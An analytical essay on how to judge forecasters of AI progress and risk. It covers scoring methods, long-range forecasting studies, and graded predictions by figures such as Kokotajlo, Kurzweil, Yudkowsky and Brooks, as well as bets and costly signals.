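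A forecaster's track record soon becomes more useful than a test of personal traits. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared the two in a tournament on world affairs. In the first season, 326 volunteers took tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge before they forecast. Their results, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in their accuracy. In the second season, with 547 paid online workers and fewer tests, the figure was 11%. Education was one of the best predictors of accuracy among the volunteers but did not help predict it among the paid workers.

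By the time 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than the traits did. After 80 questions in the first season, performance and traits together explained 57% of the differences in accuracy. At first, though, much of the predictive power of past performance came from effort. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted her later accuracy better than her past accuracy did.

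These tests measure general forecasting skill, and superforecasters, who have that skill, still underestimated AI progress. A high score is therefore a better reason to trust someone's forecast of next month's unemployment figures than their forecast of AGI.

### Scoring a forecast against the crowd

An intersubjective score rates a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, by comparing it with other people's forecasts. One version treats the crowd's average as if it were the true probability and works out the Brier score that a forecaster should then expect. If the crowd says c and she says f, her score is

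c(1 − f)² + (1 − c)f² = c(1 − c) + (f − c)²

This is the formula for an honest forecaster's expected score, but with the crowd's probability in place of her own. She gets the best possible score by agreeing with the crowd exactly.

Suppose the question is whether a country will lose at least 5% of its office jobs by 2030, and the crowd's average is 20%:

| Forecaster | Says | Score now | Real score if the jobs go | Real score if they don't |
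|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who repeats the crowd | 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Carla | 30% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Tom | 80% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The method works well on ordinary questions. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, tested it on 12 questions about the economy, American politics and the pandemic. Among the 175 people who took part in all five rounds, the correlation between these early scores and actual accuracy was 0.66. Early scores on one set of questions also predicted accuracy on another set almost as well as scores based on actual outcomes did. The method was most useful for filtering out people who make large errors, and less good at ranking the strongest forecasters.

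The method relies on individual errors cancelling out in the average, so it fails when most people make the same mistake. For example, the XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Measured against that forecast, someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25, and someone who copied it would have scored 0.02. After AI succeeded, their real scores would have been 0.25 and 0.95.

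Until a question resolves, an intersubjective score can't distinguish a crank from a lone forecaster who sees what everyone else has missed. Adding more questions doesn't help if the crowd makes the same mistake on all of them. A legislator who relied on these scores in 2022 would have put the people who expected rapid AI progress near the bottom of the ranking.

The method also rewards copying, a problem that Good Judgment raises about AI systems in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. If organisers hide the crowd's answers until everyone has replied, a good score shows that someone can work out independently what informed people think. This is useful to know about a newcomer, but it can't show that she knows more than the crowd.

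### Predicting what another group will say

On some questions, such as human extinction, no one would be left to score the forecasts. Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward careful answers to such questions. The organisers divide forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how closely she predicts the other group's median. If she expects that group to be well informed and to work hard, her best guess at their median should be her own careful estimate of the answer. In tests on questions that researchers could check, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts about as good as ordinary scoring did. The XPT's organisers also used it for their long-range questions.

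The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another works for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they point out that the method assumes more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to predict one another. But more effort may not help when there is little evidence to study, and the published results of the XPT forecasting tournament may have given forecasters an easier way. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. In a new round, someone who believes 5% but has to predict what superforecasters will say should write something close to 0.4%. The answers might then move closer together each round, even though nobody had learned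 anything about the risk.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Another approach is to check old long-range forecasts whose dates have passed, but there are few good ones. Open Philanthropy notes that many were too imprecise to score, and that the statistics needed to check a precise one may no longer exist. Tetlock, however, asked some suitable questions in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to his study of political experts. The last of these resolved in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

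Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether borders would change in 40 cases, through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock and his team counted people as specialists if they had worked or written on the topic. These are the Brier scores at 25 years, where lower is better:

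| Forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| "No change" every time | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| The base rate every time | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat the base rate, although the researchers had calculated it from what happened over those 25 years. The specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the non-specialists. They had no advantage on borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while nobody understands border changes as well.

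This is rare evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects. But only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. Participants also had about a minute per country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they call the study a proof of concept. AI is a much less promising subject because it changes fast and has no comparable history.

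The specialists were already slightly more accurate on nuclear weapons at five years, and their lead grew, which suggests an early lead may last. The XPT found no link between short-run accuracy and views about 2100, but this doesn't conflict with the specialists' result, because the XPT could only compare long-range estimates with one another, and nobody knows yet which are right.

A third subject in the 1997 survey, nuclear war, has more in common with AI catastrophe. The nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one by 2007, and a single outcome is weak evidence of which group judged the risk better. Their record doesn't help anyone choose between long-range views either, since the specialists gave a 40% chance of war within 100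 years and the others gave 42%.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe face the same problem. Suppose one gives it a 1% chance by 2030 and another gives it 20%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first will score better, but the evidence in her favour will be weak, because she gave that outcome a 99% chance and her rival gave it 80%, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.

A listener can at least check immediately whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over n five-year periods is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. People usually raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, and they were also the most accurate. Few people expect the risk from AI to stay constant, so a departure from the formula isn't necessarily a mistake.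 But it is a mistake to give AGI a lower chance of arriving by 2050 than by 2040, because anything that arrives by 2040 has also arrived by 2050.

### Can anyone put a number on AI catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments using probabilities of AI catastrophe to justify policy, because they think no validated method produces those probabilities. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction. The usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Nobody has a theory for AI like the one that lets astronomers estimate the risk of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth. Astronomers have never seen such an impact, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how quickly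 impacts become rarer with size.

Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which they could support with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections wouldn't make someone's prediction of an alien landing believable, and that human extinction from AI is just as unlike anything that person has forecast before. They add that a record can't show whether a forecaster overestimates tiny risks.

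Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better average Brier score. With the log score, it would take around a hundred million.

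These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which lets luck on ordinary events hide the tiny difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. With about 1,200 independent questions of that kind, the better forecaster's expected lead on the Brier score would be two standard deviations. Gross exaggeration would show up after fewer questions. If someone gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and her probabilities are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens.

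Organisers could therefore test how well people handle small risks, using events such as coups and bank failures. But they still wouldn't know whether the skill carries over to human extinction from AI, so the test wouldn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection.

They also suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some AI safety circles a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. They acknowledge reasons why the estimates could be too low, but find them less persuasive.

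They still support some kinds of forecasting. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on LEAP, and in their essay they welcome forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where a good record does count as evidence.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) that probabilities are useful to policymakers even for unique or rare events. Hickman argues that they complement scenarios and verbal predictions, and let people track who has been accurate about AI progress. That is a good argument for forecasting AI progress, where forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but it doesn't help much with forecasting extinction.

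A stronger reply is that decisions require an estimate, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a possible $100 billion disaster. On cost alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of disaster is above 1%. A minister who rejects it on those grounds is treating the chance as lower, even if she won't name a number. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse.

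They answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom, and that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. The minister does need some idea of the risk, but that doesn't mean anyone has the expertise to estimate it. She could start by asking whether the rule is worth having at 0.1% and at 10%. If the answer is the same, she doesn't have to decide whose probability to believe. In this example the answers differ, and she can't use any forecaster's record to tell which figure is closer.

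### Events that should change people's minds

Forecasters who can't settle a disagreement about 2100 might still agree on earlier events that would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with clear rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change if it happened or didn't.

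These answers have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, and sees a 20% chance of an event by 2030 that would raise her estimate to 30%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to 5%, because 20% of 30 plus 80% of 5 is 10. If she says she would stay at 10%, she is contradicting herself.

Breaking a forecast into steps can also uncover disagreement. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, two forecasters in 1997 both put the overall chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea at 18%, but they disagree about both steps behind that number. One gives the government a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does.

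McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by how much its answer should change a forecaster's view on average, as a percentage of the most that any question could. A question about an event that would shock everybody but almost certainly won't happen therefore gets a low rating. Their questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Even so, the highest-rated question overall, on whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective, rated only 6.3%. The highest-rated question for 2030, on whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or jobs, rated 3.6%.

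Superforecasters also seemed to find questions about concrete harm more informative, while specialists tended to prefer questions about AI's abilities and whether developers could make it pursue the goals they intend. This is weak evidence, because only eight superforecasters rated most questions. The ratings also depend on how people expect to change their minds, and they may not actually change them that way.

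In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides look for such questions together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed the approach for scientific disputes, so that opponents would design a study jointly instead of attacking each other's work. Tetlock and colleagues want each side to explain the other's view to the other's satisfaction, and to say in advance how much possible results would change their minds. If sceptics give a result a 10% chance and their opponents give it 50%, seeing that result should multiply the odds that the opponents are right by five.

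In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) looked for near-term questions whose answers could narrow disagreement about AI risk. They brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close, on average, only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

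The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would eventually do severe harm to humanity, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm could come. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that many of the differences came from broader views of the world, not just views about AI. A sceptic and a member of the worried group could both forecast the next four years well and still disagree almost as much in 2030 about the risk by 2100.

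## What have published forecasts, bets and personal sacrifices shown about their authors?

Most people deciding whom to believe about AI have no scored forecasts to consult. Instead, they hear that someone predicted today's AI years ago, won a bet, made a fortune or gave one up. A published prediction is good evidence of skill if someone other than its author graded it, it was specific enough to be proved wrong, and well-informed people at the time expected something else. Few famous predictions about AI meet all three conditions.

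### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT launched, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI with a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the editor Clara Collier (2026) went through the story with him and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

Kokotajlo expected companies to shift from competing mainly on the size of their models to letting models work longer before answering and having several check one another's work. He also expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026 and the United States to restrict China's access to chips, which it did two years earlier than in his story.

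He was wrong about other things. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He expected AI propaganda to help drive Western liberals and conservatives onto separate technology by 2026, and he expected developers to train AI agents by having them play games. He told Collier that he had been rather lucky with the exact years.

In early 2025 an outside reader picked out 35 predictions from the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and graded them. The yearly results add up as follows, although the grader made a small mistake in the totals:

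| Year | Correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Getting more than half of the predictions completely right is impressive, especially as Kokotajlo never expected every detail of the story to happen. But the grader spent only about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after hearing from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some predictions were also very vague, such as that hype would be building in 2022.

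The grader tried to allow for easy predictions by rating each one from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). All the clear misses rated at least 3. This was sensible, but by 2025 it was hard to remember how surprising each development would have seemed four years earlier. Kokotajlo's own recollection may be a better guide. He says people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI told him at the time that the essay seemed about right. So the essay is strong evidence that he understood AI better than the public, but weaker evidence that he understood it better than other insiders.

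The grader also thought that Kokotajlo had predicted the technology better than its effects on society, which should concern a legislator who wants to know about jobs. Kokotajlo denies that he generally expects AI to spread too fast. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, but he now puts the number in the billions. He had also predicted that AI would not yet have raised economic growth.

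### Grading AI 2027

Collier had thought parts of *AI 2027* read like science fiction, but the success of the earlier essay made her less comfortable dismissing it. When she asked Kokotajlo how much that success should raise her trust in him, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

His reason was that the two forecasts differ in difficulty. In the essay, AI systems progress from predicting text to holding conversations, then reasoning in steps, then acting as agents. *AI 2027* covers less time but more technological change, including AI that takes over AI research. He has also said the scenario felt more speculative to him than the essay had. The essay's success is a good reason to take the scenario's first two years seriously, because they continue familiar trends, but a much weaker reason to believe its account of what happens once AI starts to improve itself.

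Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the measures it had forecast was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that most of the looser predictions were on schedule. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. To its credit, the group preferred the lower figure because it thought the average gave computing power too much weight. It also admitted that one long passage about how companies train their models had already been true when it was published. The group clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage over its American rivals, which it had put at three to nine months and now puts at two months or less.

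A pace of 65% can be a good or a poor result, depending on what other people expected. If the group had forecast that a test score would rise by 20 points and it rose by 13, the group would have missed by seven points. Someone who expected no change would have missed by 13, but someone who expected a rise of ten would have missed by three. The group compared its scenario with events but not with rival forecasts, so its grading can't show who did best.

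The predictions for 2025 also covered less than nine months, and the claims that made *AI 2027* famous concern later years. The group calculated that if progress had stayed at 65%, the transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group's expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Good forecasters should revise their forecasts, but the group has published so many dates that someone will be able to claim success for it almost whatever happens. Scorers could prevent this by grading every dated forecast, not just the closest one.

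### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Two years later, an outside reader graded eight of the essay's main claims and found three on track, one wrong, two still open and two about later years.

Aschenbrenner's three successful forecasts were that AI would outdo college graduates at knowledge work, that computing power and efficiency would keep growing at a steady rate, and that investment would rise sharply. All three follow from the expectation that companies would keep building bigger systems and that these would keep getting better, so they are closer to one success than three. He held this view more boldly than most people, but it was common inside AI companies by 2024.

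Aschenbrenner wrongly expected freely downloadable models to fall far behind. The grader put the best Chinese ones only three to six months behind the leaders. This matters because Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to protect AI companies' secrets, and secrecy gains less time if rivals catch up within months. A commenter objected that the free models were much further behind, and the grader conceded that the verdict depended on how one read the original claim.

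The grader did much of the research and drafting with Anthropic's AI model Claude, which may have introduced errors that nobody has caught. But the grader also wrote down what would change each verdict, which few people who grade predictions do. The verdict on free models would go back to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

### How Kurzweil graded himself

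Some much older forecasts show how far authors' grades for their own predictions can differ from other people's. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. He later reviewed 147 of the predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He marked 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, according to *more on technological forecasting accuracy*. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives another of his counts, in which 102 of 108 predictions were entirely or essentially correct.

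In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and got very different results. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that other volunteers later graded his predictions for 2019.

| Grader | Predictions for | Number | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
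| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

The graders counted different numbers of predictions partly because they divided the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers treated this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Under this method, a forecaster who wrongly predicted a major change could still earn half marks by adding that it would not have reached most places yet.

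Like Kurzweil, another futurist graded his own forecasts generously. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, he reported that 88% of them were correct or essentially correct.

It is harder to say how good Kurzweil's predictions were. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, because most of the predictions were specific and could have failed in many ways. But nobody knows what a well-informed person making predictions in 1999 would have scored. One commenter suggested a good test for future predictions, which is to ask ordinary people whether they agree with each one when it appears, and to grade their answers too.

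In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good and his own assessment of their accuracy very inaccurate. Both verdicts seem fair. A reader who accepted his claim of 86% accuracy in 2010 would have trusted his predictions for 2019 far too much.

### Yudkowsky and the records of pioneers

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone else to develop and spread the fear that AI will kill everyone, and he now considers this almost certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's record gives no reason to trust his estimate more than those of other clever people who have long thought about the subject.

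Garfinkel gave several examples. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team would build such an AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing a program that would quickly improve itself without needing much computing power. Today's systems have needed vast amounts of data and computing power.

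Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples and that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thinks this is fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. But Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first prediction. Yudkowsky says that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson have favoured his side. Garfinkel thinks they have favoured Hanson's, although he notes that Hanson had praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Neither debater gave probabilities for dated events, so this disagreement can't be settled by scoring their forecasts.

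Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that most people without obvious mistakes on their record have never made a big claim. He accepts that Yudkowsky is overconfident but would still rely on him more than on almost anyone else to decide which ideas deserve attention. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker doesn't necessarily give reliable probabilities.

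Garfinkel's distinction could affect how a funder chooses between work on AI and work on preventing pandemics, as another commenter's example shows. Saving humanity from a pandemic secures its future only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, humanity survives it in one case in 10,000, compared with one in two if the chance is 50%. So a funder who takes Yudkowsky's warning seriously but puts the risk at 50% could value pandemic work 5,000 times more highly than one who accepts his figure of 99.99%.

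Listeners also need to judge a forecaster's successes and failures by the same standard. One critic refused to count Yudkowsky's successes as a track record because Yudkowsky had not stated probabilities in advance. A defender of Yudkowsky complained that the same critic had welcomed Garfinkel's list of his failed predictions, which were just as informal. The complaint seems justified. By either standard, Yudkowsky was early to see that AI would matter and has often been too sure how events would unfold.

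### The sceptics' records

People who doubt AI have made fewer dated predictions than people who believe in it, but some have done well. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor (2025) graded a collection of public claims about that year and found that most had expected too much of AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which Taylor marked mostly false. Early in 2025, Dario Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor marked false.

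The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, did better. He and Miles Brundage had listed hard tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027, and Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor marked this correct, but it is only a modest success because predicting that AI won't do something very difficult within a few months is usually safe.

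Taylor's results seem to conflict with Todd's because the two looked at different people. Todd, writing about forecasters in general, found that nearly everyone underestimated recent AI progress. Taylor collected notable public claims, and she points out that people who make such claims about the near future tend to be the ones who expect most from AI. Someone who read only those claims would have thought that forecasters expected too much of AI, although the surveys suggested they expected too little. Taylor also marked one of her own predictions from 2023 as false, because she had expected too little of AI.

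On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, some of them running to 2050, and he has reviewed them every New Year since. Few other commentators have opened themselves to this much checking. Brooks (2022) explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he was reacting to hype, such as the claim that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. His latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he failed to foresee.

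*Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* (2023) explains that Brooks dated each event in one of three ways: "by" a given year, "no earlier than" one, or "not in my lifetime", meaning after 2050. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if progress is faster than he expects, so he could set the date decades too late and still look right for years.

He also grades his own predictions, which matters when a definition is in dispute. He doesn't count Waymo's taxis as self-driving, because people still intervene occasionally. A commenter on calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard* (2026) accused him of bending the rules, since Waymo's cars in California drove about 10,000 miles in 2024 for each time a person had to take over. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) makes new predictions for the years to 2036, with the rate of human intervention as the key measure. This should leave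 less to argue about, particularly if he also says what rate would prove him wrong.

Sceptics can be as vague as enthusiasts. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner. Investment has grown enormously since then, but he said only that a winter might come, so a scorer can't count the warning as a clear miss.

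A perfect record doesn't necessarily show much foresight. In a review of futurists, Dan Luu scored the economist Bryan Caplan's predictions as 100% accurate. Caplan got there mainly by betting against people who had made bad predictions and by making very cautious ones himself. He is evidently good at spotting foolish bets, but that doesn't show he can predict when AGI will arrive.

### Two forecasts of Olympiad gold

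Yudkowsky has also made a prediction that anyone can score. In 2021 he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano looked for a question that would test their opposing views of the future. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through fast but fairly smooth growth, while Yudkowsky expected life to go on much as usual until a sudden break. Both therefore expected current trends to continue in the near term, so they struggled to find a disagreement that would resolve in time.

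Christiano and Yudkowsky chose to bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked only their reputations. AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that the answer was yes.

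Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by a factor of two. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, because each bit doubles the odds. A reader who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being right. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of about 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84), or roughly an eighth of a bit.

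This was a small victory, and both men had thought that AI would probably fail. One commenter on the post gave AI a 30% chance of success. Another thought most people working in deep learning would say more than 16%. A new play-money prediction market on the question stood at 58% until a trader who thought this far too high bet it down to 40%. Even 40% was 2.5 times the probability Yudkowsky had given to what happened. But on a similar question in the XPT in 2022, the specialists' forecast was close to Christiano's, and the superforecasters' was much lower.

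Even a factor of two may be too much. One commenter would have given Yudkowsky only about 5% more weight, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano accepted that it would be reasonable not to update much. He described the forecast as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on the deeper disagreement. But he had said in advance that an AI winning gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which made it harder for him to explain the result away.

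It would take a great many questions like this to settle the matter. Suppose that the true chance was always 16%, and that Yudkowsky always said 16% and Christiano 8%. Yudkowsky would gain one bit on 16% of the questions and lose 0.13 bits on the rest, for an average gain of

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to about 6.6 bits, so he would need around 130 independent questions to expect a lead that large.

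### What a bet reveals

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet with Michael Vassar on the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the blogger Zvi as referee if the two disagreed about the result. The bettor who wrote it also asked readers how winning such bets could get people to change their minds.

A bet reveals less about what someone believes than a probability does. Taylor lists a bet by Tamay Besiroglu that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. He got odds of 3 to 1 in his favour, so the bet makes sense for him if he thinks the chance is above 25%, whether he believes it is 30% or 95%. If he wins, nobody will be able to calculate how much credit he deserves unless he has also published his probability.

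A willingness to bet also doesn't show that someone is right. The programmer Victor Taelin said in 2024 that he would stake up to $100,000 on his company having AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a computer proof system as well as he could. Taylor marked the prediction false. Taelin's offer showed that he was serious, but listeners who took it as a sign of inside knowledge would have been misled.

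Bets also work badly for the most important questions. People dislike tying up money for a decade when they could bet on something that resolves next month. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a bet on whether the world economy would double over a four-year period before AI ended the world. Yudkowsky could win only shortly before the end, so he would have little time to spend the money.

### Trading profits

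Prediction markets such as Kalshi let people make many small bets at public prices. Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

His money grew about 55,000-fold, or nearly 16 doublings. If every price on the market were fair, no strategy would give a trader more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this. The result still doesn't prove skill, because if a million people each risked $35 using the strategy most likely to reach this return, up to 18 of them could succeed by luck, and the losers would go unreported.

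Probably far fewer than a million people have tried anything so extreme, and fees make it even harder, so some kind of skill seems more likely than pure luck. It would help to know how many separate bets he made and what he bet on. A thousand small gains would be much stronger evidence of skill than 16 huge ones. A trader can also profit by reacting to news a few minutes before others do, without knowing anything about next year. This may be why his firm could miss the top five in the Metaculus Cup, where forecasters can't choose only the questions on which a price looks wrong.

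A modest profit can be hard to tell from luck. Another firm, FutureSearch, started with $100,000 on Kalshi in June and was up 6% by September. If it had made 100 independent even-money bets of $1,000 each, luck alone would typically have moved the total by about $10,000 in either direction, so a $6,000 gain would be weak evidence of skill. The firm's real bets may have been safer, which would make the gain stronger evidence.

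Investors can also bet on AI through the stock market, and Aschenbrenner has founded a fund to do so. Audited accounts would rule out invented profits and show losses as well as gains. But somebody who bought shares in ten chip makers before the AI boom made only one good prediction. If a fund gained 50% in a year when chip shares overall gained 45%, the manager's choice of shares added only about five percentage points. Funds that bet on AI too early, or against it, may have closed and so be missing from any comparison of funds.

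Consistent trading profits after costs are stronger evidence of skill than beating a "no change" rule, because market prices already reflect what many other people know. But an economist may be right that AI will transform work and still lose money, because other investors expected it too and had already pushed up share prices.

### Giving up money

Some people have risked a lot of money to be free to say what they think about AI. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

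Economists call such an act a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. Employers can't see directly how able an applicant is. If less able people find it much harder to get a degree, having one reveals ability even if the course taught nothing useful. A signal works only if it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is meant to show.

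Suppose an employee must give up $1 million in shares to warn the public about her company's AI:

| Employee | What giving the warning is worth to her | Gives up the shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't believe the warning but wants attention | $200,000 | No |
| Believes the warning and is right | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Believes the warning and is wrong | $1.5 million | Yes |

The sacrifice distinguishes the first employee from the other two, so it is good evidence of sincerity. But it can't help us tell the second from the third, because an employee who is wrong gives up no more by issuing the warning than one who is right.

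Knowing that an insider is sincere still has some value, because it removes one reason to ignore what they say. Suppose sincere insiders are twice as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, while attention-seekers are equally likely to give it either way. If the warning could have come from either kind of person, it should less than double the odds that the danger is real. Once a sacrifice has ruled out attention-seekers, the warning should double those odds, but no more than that, even if the insider gave up $10 million.

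The sacrifice may also feel smaller to the employee than it looks to outsiders. If she thinks AI will probably kill everyone by 2035, she can't expect much use from shares she planned to sell in 2040. An employee who thinks the company is greatly overvalued will also find its shares easy to give up. Two employees with opposite beliefs about what AI can do could therefore make what looks like the same sacrifice.

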